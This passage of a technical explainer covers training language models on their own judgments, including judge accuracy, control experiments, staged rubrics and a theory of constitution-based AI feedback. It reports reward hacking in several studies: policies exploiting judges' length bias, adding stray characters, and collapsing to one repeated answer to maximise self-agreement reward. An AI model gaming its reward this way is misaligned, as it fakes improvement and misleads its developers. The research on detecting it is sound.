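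The benefit carried over slightly to other tasks. Training the model on eight tasks together raised its average accuracy on five unseen tasks from 39.3% to 40.9%. The team also reports gains of about 15% in school mathematics and 14% in programming for two newer models with 3 billion parameters. It tested no larger models, so the experiments don't show how well the method works at the scale of current leading models.

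### Language models as reward models

Developers now use language models as judges when training large systems. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own rubric-guided reward model, and Kimi K2's training used rubric-based comparisons of its own answers. Neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning whether answers that score 80% are right about 80% of the time.

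In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues ran one of the clearest tests of self-feedback in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 problems without giving the judge the answers, then tested the trained model on five competitions with known answers. The table compares different judges. A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that were correct on a separate set of right and wrong solutions, where guessing would score about 50%.

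| Judge | Judge accuracy | Policy's math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 35.2% |
| The same Qwen3-1.7B model | 56.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after training as a judge | 56.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B after training as a judge | 81.1% | 43.4% |

A judge only slightly better than chance was enough to improve the policy. This fits the odds rule, under which a judge that correctly labels 56.6% of both right and wrong answers would raise accuracy from 35.2% to about 41%. The match is only rough, because the judge was tested on different problems from those used in the competitions.

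The judge's advantage may have come from extra computation. It reasoned before each verdict, while the policy answered the training problems with its separate reasoning mode turned off. If so, self-feedback may have taught the policy to quickly reach some conclusions it could already reach by thinking for longer.

Training the small judge to evaluate its own answers hardly changed its accuracy and did not improve the policy further. A larger judge helped much more. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that strong results require a substantial difference in ability between judge and policy, though their self-feedback run produced some improvement without one.

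Judge size seems to matter less on some open-ended tasks. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5B model that judged itself came close to the results of training with judges as large as 30B on medical, scientific and research questions. How a judge scores answers can matter more than its size. *ACE-RL* (2025) had judges check writing against specific constraints instead of giving an overall verdict. A 4B model trained on its own checks rose from 72.4 to 81.8 on a writing benchmark. When trained on overall verdicts, it reached 78.2 with a 4B judge and 79.7 with an 8B one.

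A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of creative writing to reason before answering and others to answer immediately. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, those that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak ratings. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, a developer choosing between judges should run a short training trial with each, since accuracy on fixed examples may rank them in the wrong order.

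### Controls that separate the causes

To find where a gain came from, developers can repeat the training with one change at a time, keeping the prompts, starting model and settings the same. The table lists the most useful comparisons.

| Control | What to run | Sign that judgment was not the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Fine-tune the starting model on the labeler's own unselected answers | This matches the feedback-trained policy |
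| Best-of-N | Let the same judge choose among the starting model's answers | The trained policy gains far more than selection does |
| Length | Compare answers of equal length | The gain disappears |
| Format | Reward only the required answer format | This produces the same gain |
| Random reward | Replace the judge's scores with coin flips | This produces the same gain |
| Unrelated evaluator | Grade with known answers, people or an independent model | The gain appears only under the original judge |

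Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained Qwen3-1.7B, but they used a 27B model as the judge, so this was not self-feedback. Training with the judge raised the policy's accuracy on 500 math problems from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the true answers raised it to 76.9%, while random rewards added only 0.65 points. The judge's scores therefore caused most of the gain and worked about as well as an answer key. Random rewards have improved other Qwen models in earlier work, so this control is especially important for that family.

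The researchers also evaluated one checkpoint twice and got 74.85% and 73.90%. Differences of a point or two between runs can therefore be noise, even on 500 problems.

**Imitation.** When the labeler is a different model, this control shows whether training on the labeler's answers would have improved the policy as much as training on its preferences did. In self-feedback, those answers are the policy's own, so the control tests whether further training alone changes anything. When Pang and colleagues ran it on news summaries, fine-tuning on the model's own summaries left their similarity score against human-written summaries at 0.886, while training on the model's ratings raised it to 0.899, a small gain that imitation can't explain.

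If the trained policy's single answers are about as good as the starting model's best-of-N answers, sharpening probably explains the gain. A much larger gain may still be real, because training on one prompt can improve answers to others, but length and format should then be checked more closely.

It also helps to run best-of-N on the trained policy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studied models rewarded for agreeing with their own most common answer. Before training, using a separate reward model to choose among 32 answers gave 60.3% accuracy. After training, it gave 52.6%, and accuracy fell in all six runs. Training can thus make a policy lose good answers that a selector could have found, and testing single answers may not reveal the loss.

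Developers can adjust for length after training, as Lee and colleagues did, or discourage long outputs during training. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to instructions and rewarded them for staying near the length of a reference answer. Without that reward, outputs grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times the reference length, and scores rose in a way that suggested the models were exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers. *SERL* (2025), in which a model compares its own responses, instead gives a larger reward to winning responses that are shorter.

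Adjusting for length afterwards can remove real improvement, because a longer summary may be better for covering more. Training at a fixed length is a cleaner test. Something like this happened naturally in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, where Qwen3-32B graded its own answers to health questions. Its score kept rising after its answers reached the maximum length, so at least the later gains didn't come from writing more.

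Training can raise a model's score by teaching it the expected answer format without improving its reasoning, because an automatic grader may mark a correct answer wrong when it appears in an unexpected place. The simplest check is to train with every reward except the judge's. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) did this for a model that detects fake faces in images. On one benchmark, rewards for format and accuracy alone cut the error from 0.288 to 0.270, slightly better than the 0.273 with the judge included. The judge helped only on a harder benchmark, so with one test set the researchers could have missed its benefit or credited it with a gain it didn't cause.

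Formatting can also affect human evaluators. Lee and colleagues found that trained policies often ended their summaries with stray periods or spaces, possibly a form of reward hacking. They removed these characters before evaluation.

Where known answers exist, they are the best way to evaluate the trained model. Otherwise, the evaluator should come from a different model family from the training judge and preferably use different criteria. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026) trained a job-search system with a Qwen judge and evaluated it with a Llama model and a rubric not used in training. *How2Everything* had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade its outputs, and the gains persisted.

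An evaluator can be related to the labeler in less obvious ways. Raychev and colleagues graded their policies with the same 32B model whose preferences they had used as labels to train the smaller judges. That model answered without reasoning first, as did the judges that did better. When they used a different evaluator, the overall result was inconclusive.

Agreement between judge and evaluator can also change during training. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a coding model that compared its own solutions after they had passed tests. Every ten steps, the researchers checked 200 of its comparisons against those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement stayed at around 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Late in training it declined somewhat, while performance on the coding tasks kept improving. If performance had stalled as agreement fell, the checks would have shown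 roughly when the model's judgments stopped being useful.

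## Keeping the gain over many rounds

A model that has improved by training on its own judgments can judge its new answers and train again. The gains usually shrink within a few rounds, and under some rewards the model eventually gets worse. Developers can delay this by changing the criteria for judging answers, but the longest-lasting example so far also relied on criteria that people wrote.

### Why self-training stops

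Each round needs a generation–verification gap of its own, measured on the policy as it now stands. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, show that the gap for a judge choosing between two responses is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{gap}(\pi)=\mu(\pi)\,\nu(\pi)$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy's *quality diversity*, the average difference in quality between two of its responses to the same prompt. The other factor, $\nu$, is the judge's skill, or how far its accuracy at picking the better response exceeds 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. When answers are either right or wrong, the product $\mu\nu$ is the earlier best-of-two formula, $2p(1-p)(a-\tfrac12)$.

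They also prove that a small training step changes average quality in proportion to the gap. If the reward is a response's win rate against the policy's other responses, and the KL penalty $\beta$ is large, then

$$\text{change in quality}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{gap}(\pi)}{2\beta}$$

Suppose a policy is right half the time on a question, and the judge picks the right answer in 70% of pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. The gap is 10 points. Once the policy is right 90% of the time, the gap with the same judge is only 3.6 points. If the remaining mistakes are so plausible that the judge's accuracy on these pairs falls to 55%, the gap is 0.9 points.

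The gap can also close while the policy still makes many mistakes. Its responses to each question may have become all right or all wrong, so they no longer differ in quality, or they may still differ but the judge cannot tell which is better.

With reward hacking, the judge's skill becomes negative, so further training lowers quality.

### Repeated rounds on mathematics

Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B. In each round, the current model wrote answers, reasoned briefly about whether each was correct, and trained on the ones it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the large models as in the small ones. The pattern was the same on MATH, a set of competition problems.

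The judging format affected how long the gap lasted. With multiple-choice verdicts, the 7B model's gap nearly disappeared after one round. This format changed accuracy sharply on individual questions, while judging with written reasoning improved it slightly on most of them. A large gap in the first round may therefore leave only a small one in the second.

Some of the first-round improvement came from learning to format answers correctly rather than from judgment. The 7B and 14B models became more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on. Before training, a lenient grader found correct answers that a strict one missed because they weren't in the required format. That difference disappeared after one round.

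The team also measured *pass@k*, the share of questions on which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Over the rounds, the 7B model's pass@k rose for small $k$, including a single attempt, but fell for large $k$.

An invented example with two questions shows how both can happen. Training makes the usual answer more common, which helps on question A and hurts on question B:

| | Right on one try, before → after | Right within 32 tries, before → after |
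|---|---|---|
| Question A | 60% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Question B | 5% → 1% | 81% → 28% |
| Average | 32.5% → 45.5% | 90% → 64% |

Song and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't recognize correct answers they rarely gave, so filtering removed some of those answers. This loss also limits later rounds, so developers who plan several rounds should track success over many attempts as well as on a single attempt.

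### When agreement is the reward

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested much longer training with a simpler signal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Solutions that ended in the most common answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. The researchers recalculated the most common answer throughout training, so the target changed as the model did.

Researchers trained a model on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the training sets, its peak accuracy matched the peak from training on the true answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems, it matched training on the true answers at first, but its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Its peak accuracy there was about 75% of the final accuracy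 from training on the true answers.

During the collapse, the reward suddenly jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. Its outputs became nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This behavior is optimal under the reward, because a model that answers 7 to every question always agrees with itself. Training on the easier MATH problems delayed the collapse, but the model still collapsed after more than two passes through them.

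The KL penalty used in training had a coefficient of only 0.001. A stronger penalty might have delayed the collapse but also made the improvements smaller. The sudden jumps in reward and in distance from the starting model are also useful warnings because developers can see them without knowing the correct answers.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Early stopping.** They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough.
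- **Fixed labels.** The starting model voted once on every problem, and the policy trained on those stored answers. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as with changing labels.
- **Easier problems.** They kept only the third of DAPO on which the model's votes agreed most. Accuracy held up over three passes through the data and reached about the level of training on true answers for the full set.

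The result with fixed labels suggests that most of the benefit came from information already in the starting model's votes. Updating the votes added little and allowed the policy to change its own target. But if a fixed label is wrong, it stays wrong throughout training.

The researchers also trained the model directly on 30 test problems, without using their answers, and saw no collapse. For nearly every problem, the model settled on a single answer. Its responses then all earned the same reward, so training no longer changed the model. The researchers suggest that larger datasets are riskier because a steady supply of new problems keeps pushing the model toward a shortcut that works on all of them.

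### New ability or better use of old ability

A model may score higher on one attempt because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably finds solutions it used to find only sometimes. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares success on one attempt with success within 32 attempts to tell these two cases apart.

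Their main test used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver uses their statements to work out which. Google's Gemma 3 4B wrote eight solutions to each training puzzle and judged every solution 16 times. If at least 60% of the verdicts on a solution agreed, the researchers used that verdict as its label. Otherwise, they discarded the solution. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer solutions it had judged correct. The training puzzles involved two or three people, while the test puzzles involved two to eight.

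The table shows the results after each round. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Rounds of training | Puzzles, one try | Puzzles, 32 tries | MATH500, one try | MATH500, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 40.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 44.1% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 94.0% |

On the puzzles, success on one try rose by 13 points, while success within 32 tries rose by less than one. The model had mostly become more likely to give solutions it could already produce, as the theory of sharpening predicts. The improvement still helps a user who sees only one answer.

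However, the 32-try figure is a rough measure of ability because these puzzles are easy to guess. A puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers. Averaged over puzzles with two to eight people, random guessing would find the right answer within 32 tries about 60% of the time. Training makes a model's answers less varied, so it makes fewer lucky guesses, and this could hide some new ability. The MATH500 answers are much harder to guess and show the same pattern, though a starting rate of 93.8% left little room to improve.

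Accuracy on the largest puzzles, with six to eight people, also rose from 10.3% to 19.7%, even though the model had trained only on small ones. The training therefore did more than help the model memorize answers. It may have led the model to use a sound method more often, and that method also worked on larger puzzles.

The third round may have added nothing. Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for labeling solutions in that round. The best gave 44.1%, but the other three gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, below the second round's 43.3%. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

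The model could still learn more from the puzzles, but its own labels no longer provided useful signal. One round of training on true labels for the same small puzzles raised accuracy to 46.6%, more than three rounds of self-feedback did. One round of self-feedback followed by one round on true labels raised it to 53.2%.

It is less clear why that signal ran out, because the judge had improved. On a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the judge accepted 62% of the right ones after the first round of training, up from 52%, and 18% of the wrong ones, down from 42%. By the odds rule, an acceptance now multiplied the odds that a solution was right by 3.4, up from 1.2, so the second round should have helped more than it did. The model may have been giving similar solutions to each puzzle by then, or the judge may have done worse on the remaining mistakes than on the sample. The sample results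 don't distinguish between these explanations.

Training on self-feedback came closest to matching training on true labels when a larger model also revised its work. The model criticized and rewrote solutions it had judged wrong, for up to four rounds. If it judged the new version correct, the two versions became a training pair. This raised Gemma 3 12B from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training on true labels, but the 1B model stayed at 7.8%. Ability matters because a weaker model can spoil correct solutions when it revises them. In a sample of 100, one round of revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong solutions but spoiled 12 right ones.

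Using more prompts didn't replace the missing signal. When the team trained the 4B model on its own labels for general reasoning problems, increasing the number of preference pairs from 5,000 to 20,000 helped, but going to 40,000 brought little further improvement and lowered accuracy on two of the tests.

### Adding one criterion at a time

Stories have no answer key and no most common answer, so self-feedback on them depends on comparing their quality. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction using its own comparisons. They first checked for a generation–verification gap by having the model compare its stories in pairs and pick an overall winner. GPT-5.2, the evaluator, judged these picks better than single unselected stories, even when the model chose between only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model in the same family.

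Their training method gives the judge a rubric one criterion at a time:

1. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the stories in pairs, using one criterion at a time.
3. A story's score on a criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats.
4. The newest criterion counts for half the reward, and the older ones share the other half equally.
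5. Reinforcement learning makes stories with above-average rewards more likely.
6. Every 100 steps, a new criterion joins the others, until all 13 are in use.

If $s_m(y)$ is story $y$'s win rate on criterion $m$, and $k$ criteria are in use, the reward for $k>1$ is

$$R(y)=\frac12\,s_k(y)+\frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1}s_m(y)$$

Suppose there are five criteria. A story that beats six of the other seven in its group on the newest criterion and three of the seven on each older one gets a reward of about 0.64. The average reward in each group is 0.5.

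That average can't rise during training, which avoids a weakness of absolute scores. If a judge rates stories from 1 to 10, the policy's stories may eventually all get a 9 or 10, and the scores no longer distinguish them. Comparisons still produce winners and losers, but they don't remove the judge's biases. A bias toward ornate prose would still determine which stories win.

Judging criteria separately also makes it clearer what the policy should change. If a judge combines 13 equally important criteria into one verdict, each criterion has only a small influence on the result. In a simplified model of close comparisons, that verdict carries about 1/169 as much information about a particular criterion as a separate verdict on it would. Separate verdicts require 13 times as many comparisons, so for the same total number of comparisons, they provide about 13 times as much information about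 each criterion. This assumes that the judge can tell the criteria apart. Separate verdicts would help much less if the judge preferred the same story on every criterion.

The researchers chose the 100-step interval after training several models on one criterion each. The models kept improving on their own criterion for all 200 steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked near step 100 and then declined. A story might gain tension, for example, while its plot becomes less coherent. Adding a new criterion at that point changes the target before the model over-optimizes for the old one.

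### How well the staged rubric worked

The main comparison was with a *static rubric*, in which the judge applies all the criteria from the start and gives an absolute score. With the static rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the starting model leveled off between about 55% and 65%. With the staged rubric, the win rate kept rising and reached about 75% by step 1,300.

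The staged rubric also preserved more variety. *Entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the model's word choices are, ended at 93% of its starting value under the staged rubric and 73% under the static one. The staged-rubric model's stories repeated phrases less than the starting model's, while the static-rubric model's stories repeated them more, and some contained stray words in other languages.

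Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the starting model and one from the trained model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and the team found no significant bias toward longer stories. All three agreed on about 71% of the comparisons, which is moderate agreement for a matter of taste.

With GPT-5.2 as the evaluator, training raised the 4B model's win rate against Qwen3-8B from 12.1% to 40.0%, and against Qwen3-14B from 1.8% to 27.9%. Self-feedback had closed much of the performance gap with these larger models, though the 4B model still lost to both more often than it won. The improvements were smaller with other evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's writing to the starting model's in 59.2% of comparisons, but gave the trained model a slightly lower average score when grading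 each piece separately.

Motwani and colleagues also tested the method on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading rubrics. They used 13 general criteria, such as factual correctness and recognizing emergencies, and added one every 50 steps. The table separates the effect of pairwise comparisons from that of adding criteria in stages. The fiction column shows win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-5.2, and the health column shows improvement over the starting model's score.

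| Training reward | Fiction | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Static rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Static rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | not reported |
| Staged rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| Staged rubric, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | +14.6% |

In fiction, most of the improvement came from comparing stories in pairs, and the staged rubric didn't help without those comparisons. In health, most of it came from adding the criteria in stages. The researchers suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so absolute scores are already fairly reliable. For example, it is easier to check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects than to judge how clear a story's plot is.

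On HealthBench, the full method also slightly outperformed training with a separate rubric for each conversation, which improved the score by 13.5%. Its advantage was much larger on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, where it improved the score by 25.4%, compared with 10.5% for separate rubrics and 7.5% for the static rubric.

Small differences in the fiction results may be noise. The researchers repeated the training with the criteria in three random orders. On the benchmark in the table, these runs did as well as the planned order or better, with win rates from 73.9% to 81.0%. On another writing benchmark, they ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%, while the planned order reached 69.3%. The four-point advantage of the staged rubric over a static one with pairwise comparisons is therefore weak evidence that staging improves fiction. Staging's effect on variety is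 a better reason to use it for long runs, since entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps without it.

Adding a KL penalty reduced the fiction win rate to 50.5%, leaving almost no improvement. The penalty seems to have prevented useful changes here as well as harmful ones. The method relies on changing the criteria to keep the policy from exploiting its judge, instead of using a penalty.

### What came from outside the model

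The judge stayed the same throughout training, so the finished policy writes better stories than the judge would. This is strong evidence that a model's judgments can improve its writing in a field without correct answers, especially because people confirmed the result.

But people also wrote the rubric, so outside information entered the training. Its 13 criteria include whether a story shows emotion through action and whether it avoids a moralizing ending. The model had presumably learned about such advice in pretraining. The rubric specified which parts of that knowledge to apply when judging, much as the constitution did in Constitutional AI.

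The outside contribution is clearer in health, where the researchers drew the criteria partly from HealthBench's own grading rubrics, so the training target resembled the evaluation standard. The result shows that a model can apply expert criteria to its own answers and learn from them. It is weaker evidence about whether the model would have known which criteria mattered.

All the versions in the table used criteria that originally came from people. Developers could find out how much those criteria contributed by repeating the training with a judge that is asked only which story is better, and again with criteria the model writes itself. If the model's own criteria worked as well, the case for self-feedback would be much stronger. Motwani's team identifies automatic discovery of criteria as a next step.

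The rubric also limits what the experiment shows about long training. The run ended at step 1,300, when the thirteenth criterion had received its 100 steps. If training had continued, the target would have stopped changing, and the policy might have started to exploit it as it did the single criteria. A longer run may need more criteria and a way to check that each still improves overall quality.

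### Training the judge as well

*SERL* trains the same model as both writer and judge. Qwen3-8B writes four responses to a prompt and compares each pair four times, twice in each order. A response gets a reward for the comparisons it wins, adjusted for length as described in the previous section. The judge gets a reward when a verdict agrees with the ranking that all the verdicts produce, and a penalty when it disagrees.

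The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general instructions, rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for the judge, it reached only 54.5%, so training the judge accounted for most of the improvement on this test. Controls for known biases also mattered. When the researchers stopped swapping the order of responses, the judge came to prefer whichever came second. When they removed the length control, summaries grew to an average of more than 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, compared with about 600 when the control was in place.

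The judge's reward has the same weakness as majority voting, because it measures consistency and not correctness. If most verdicts favor confident-sounding answers, those answers rise in the ranking, and the judge then earns rewards for favoring them again. A frozen judge's bias doesn't grow, though the policy can still learn to exploit it.

The published progress covers only 48 training steps. Steps differ in size between experiments, but majority voting on DAPO improved for hundreds of steps before it collapsed. A short run therefore can't show whether a judge trained this way stays reliable. Developers who use this method for longer should regularly compare the judge's verdicts with outside labels, because the judge can agree with itself more often without its judgments improving.

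## Why a model might judge values better than it acts on them

The theory of sharpening explains self-improvement by the computation needed to search for good answers, but this explains little about values. When a model tells a user how to get into a neighbor's wifi, a harmless reply was easy to find, since a one-line refusal would have been enough.

A search also needs a test of success. Anyone can check a finished sudoku for repeated digits and get the same result. There is no such test for which reply is less harmful, so the labeler can rely only on its own training. Writing a reply that is both safe and useful may take some search, but the labeler still has to decide which candidates are safe.

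If self-feedback improves a model's values, its labels must contain information that the policy already has but doesn't use. Young offers an account of what that information is.

### The latent value hypothesis

According to Young's *latent value hypothesis*, pretraining gives a model a lot of information about human values, since the training text includes ethical debates, safety guidelines and decisions about what to remove from websites. The model uses little of this information in ordinary generation, because it learned to predict every kind of text, and most text isn't about values. When the model judges responses against a constitution, the question is directly about values, so the model draws on this information. Training on the resulting labels then connects the information to what the model writes.

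Young turns this into a mathematical model. As a language model processes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, its internal activity forms a long list of numbers, $h(x,y)$. The list marks a point in a space with many dimensions, and a direction in that space can stand for a property such as harmfulness. The inner product $\langle h,v\rangle$, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, measures how far the response lies along direction $v$. The theory uses three directions:

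- **The true-value direction, $v^*$.** The true safety of a response is $S=\langle h,v^*\rangle+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the part of its safety that the model's activity doesn't capture.
- **The generation direction, $w$.** The starting policy's log probability for a response is $\langle h,w\rangle$ plus a constant for each prompt, so $w$ describes what the model tends to write.
- **The constitution direction, $v_c$.** Under constitution $c$, the labeler gives each response the score $s=\langle h,v_c\rangle$ and prefers one response to another according to the difference in their scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

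### What training does to the policy

The best policy under a reward and a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(s/\beta)$. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\langle h,w\rangle+\tfrac1\beta\langle h,v_c\rangle+\text{const}=\langle h,\;w+\lambda v_c\rangle+\text{const},\qquad \lambda=\tfrac1\beta$$

Training therefore adds a multiple of the constitution direction to the generation direction, and a weaker penalty adds more of it.

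Whether this makes responses safer depends on what the added direction has to do with $v^*$. For small $\lambda$, the factor $\exp(\lambda s)$ is close to $1+\lambda s$, and reweighting by it changes average safety by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb E[S]\;\approx\;\lambda\,\text{Cov}(s,S)\;=\;\lambda\,\langle\Sigma v_c,\,v^*\rangle$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$ over the policy's own responses. A small amount of training helps if the labeler's scores have a positive covariance with true safety, meaning that safer responses tend to score higher. The same covariance, with accuracy in place of true safety, determined the sign of the generation–verification gap on questions with known answers. If responses vary equally in every direction, the covariance is positive when $v_c$ and $v^*$ are less than 90 degrees apart.

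Straight directions make the theory easy to picture, but Young's appendix shows that the covariance condition for improvement holds even when safety and the labeler's score are both curved functions of the model's activity.

### A two-dimensional example

Young illustrates the theory with a model that has only two internal numbers. The first measures safety, so $v^*=(1,0)$. The second measures something unrelated, such as fluency. The generation direction is $w=(0.1,\,0.995)$, so the policy gives fluency far more weight than safety. A good constitution activates $v_c=(0.95,\,0.31)$, and a bad one activates $(-0.8,\,0.6)$. With $\lambda=1$, training adds one of these to $w$.

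In the results table, the *cosine* with $v^*$ measures how closely the policy's direction matches the safety direction. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For two responses that differ only in safety, by one unit, the last column gives the safer one's share of their combined probability.

| Policy | Direction | Cosine with $v^*$ | Share of the safer response |
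|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.10, 0.995) | 0.10 | 52% |
| Good constitution | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.63 | 74% |
| Bad constitution | (−0.70, 1.595) | −0.40 | 33% |

The good constitution turns the policy's near-indifference to safety into a clear preference for it. The bad one makes the policy prefer the less safe response, which it didn't do before training. Both also strengthen the preference for fluency, because neither points purely along the safety axis. A real constitution could have the same side effect on length or tone.

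A weaker penalty wouldn't fix the good constitution's small error. As $\lambda$ grows, the policy's direction approaches $v_c$, whose cosine with $v^*$ is 0.95, rather than $v^*$. Young expects repeated rounds to give the same result if the constitution keeps activating the same direction. If training changes which direction the constitution activates, the policy could drift, possibly toward harm.

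Young also presents a theorem that harmful constitutions exist. Young argues that pretraining text includes forums that endorse deception and violence, so some prompt should retrieve those norms. However, the proof assumes that a prompt can activate such a direction, which is most of what needs proving. Young's more useful point is that a harmful constitution need not look harmful. Young suggests that principles such as "authenticity" or "not being preachy" might unintentionally lower safety, though no experiment supports these examples.

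The example also shows that the same model, with the same knowledge, becomes safer or less safe depending on which written principles it receives.

### The ceiling

Even a perfect constitution can only retrieve what the model encodes. Young measures how much the model encodes with the *encoding quality* $\rho$, the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the model's activity captures. $\rho$ is 1 when the model encodes everything relevant and 0 when it encodes nothing relevant.

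Suppose the safety of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Someone who knows the truth and picks the safer of two random responses gets one that is, on average, $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ safer than a random response, where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. A labeler with the ideal constitution gains only $\rho$ times as much. The shortfall is therefore at least

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

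With $\rho=0.8$ and $\sigma=1$, perfect knowledge would give a gain of 0.56, while the labeler's gain is 0.45, about a fifth less. Such a labeler would pick the safer response in about 80% of pairs, which is a fairly ordinary level of accuracy. More preference labels don't recover the lost benefit, because the missing information isn't in the model. Young concludes that developers may gain more from a larger labeler than from more labels, provided that larger models encode values better.

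The proof covers a choice between two responses, and Young says, without giving details, that standard arguments extend it to training in general. The shortfall depends on how strongly the procedure selects. If the procedure picked the best of eight responses instead of the best of two, the same labeler would fall short by about 0.28, though this is still a fifth of the possible gain.

The bound is also optimistic because it assumes that the constitution activates exactly $v^*$. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and the constitution's cosine is 0.95, as in the example, the labeler's correlation with true safety drops to 0.76 and the shortfall rises to about 0.14. Young acknowledges this as a separate limit, since a model could encode values perfectly and still have no prompt that retrieves them.

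### What the theory takes for granted

Young ran no experiments, so the case for the hypothesis rests on its assumptions and on earlier findings. Young's central claim is that the constitution direction lies closer to true values, $v^*$, than the generation direction, $w$, does. Young assumes that only a small fraction $\eta$ of pretraining text bears on values, so the cosine between $w$ and $v^*$ is about $\eta$. Young also assumes that the constitution direction's cosine with $v^*$ is close to 1. The two cosines therefore differ by about $1-\eta$, which is close to 1 because $\eta$ is small.

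The derivation's second supposition is that a model asked to pick the less harmful reply draws on something close to true values, which is exactly what a skeptic doubts. The first supposition is doubtful too. A model can pick up decent behavior from text that isn't about values, because even an ordinary email that never mentions ethics shows how people treat one another. And the text that is about values includes the deceitful and violent forums on which Young's other theorem relies.

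AI feedback can improve a model even if the model judges values no better than it acts on them. Young's abstract includes the condition that the constitution direction match true values better than the generation direction does, but the theorem requires only a positive covariance. Suppose a policy already favors safety strongly, with $w=(0.9,\,0.44)$, and the constitution is mediocre, with $v_c=(0.3,\,0.95)$. At $\lambda=1$, the policy's weight on safety rises from 0.9 to 1.2, and its probability of choosing the safer response in the pair rises from 71% to 77%. The judge is much worse than the writer but still helps, as weak judges did on questions with known answers. So when AI feedback makes a model safer, that is evidence that the labels contain a useful signal, but not that the model judges values better than it acts on them.

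Young also cites Lee and colleagues to support the ceiling, reporting that alignment quality falls by 4% with a smaller labeler and by another 11% with the smallest. But these figures measure how often the labeler agreed with people about summaries. The trained policies differed much less, as the earlier comparison of labelers showed. Agreement about summaries is also weak evidence of how well a model encodes harm.

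Some values have a right amount. A reply can be too timid or too assertive, too brief or too detailed, so no single direction is always better. A labeler that always favors more assertiveness helps a timid policy at first but harms it once training pushes it past the right level. Young calls this a genuine limitation. It applies more to the version of the theory with straight directions than to AI feedback itself, since a labeler told to penalize both extremes could give its highest scores to replies in the middle, and the general covariance condition allows for that.

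The single direction $v^*$ is also a simplification. Young also considers several value directions, in which case a constitution improves them all only if its effect lies within 90 degrees of each. If helpfulness and harmlessness are 60 degrees apart, a third of the directions in their plane improve both, and if they are 120 degrees apart, only a sixth do. Young writes that most constitutions improve both whenever the angle is below 90 degrees, but this is true only if a constitution's effect usually points close to the values it names. People also disagree about what the true values are, and no choice of directions resolves that disagreement.

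### What models encode before alignment training

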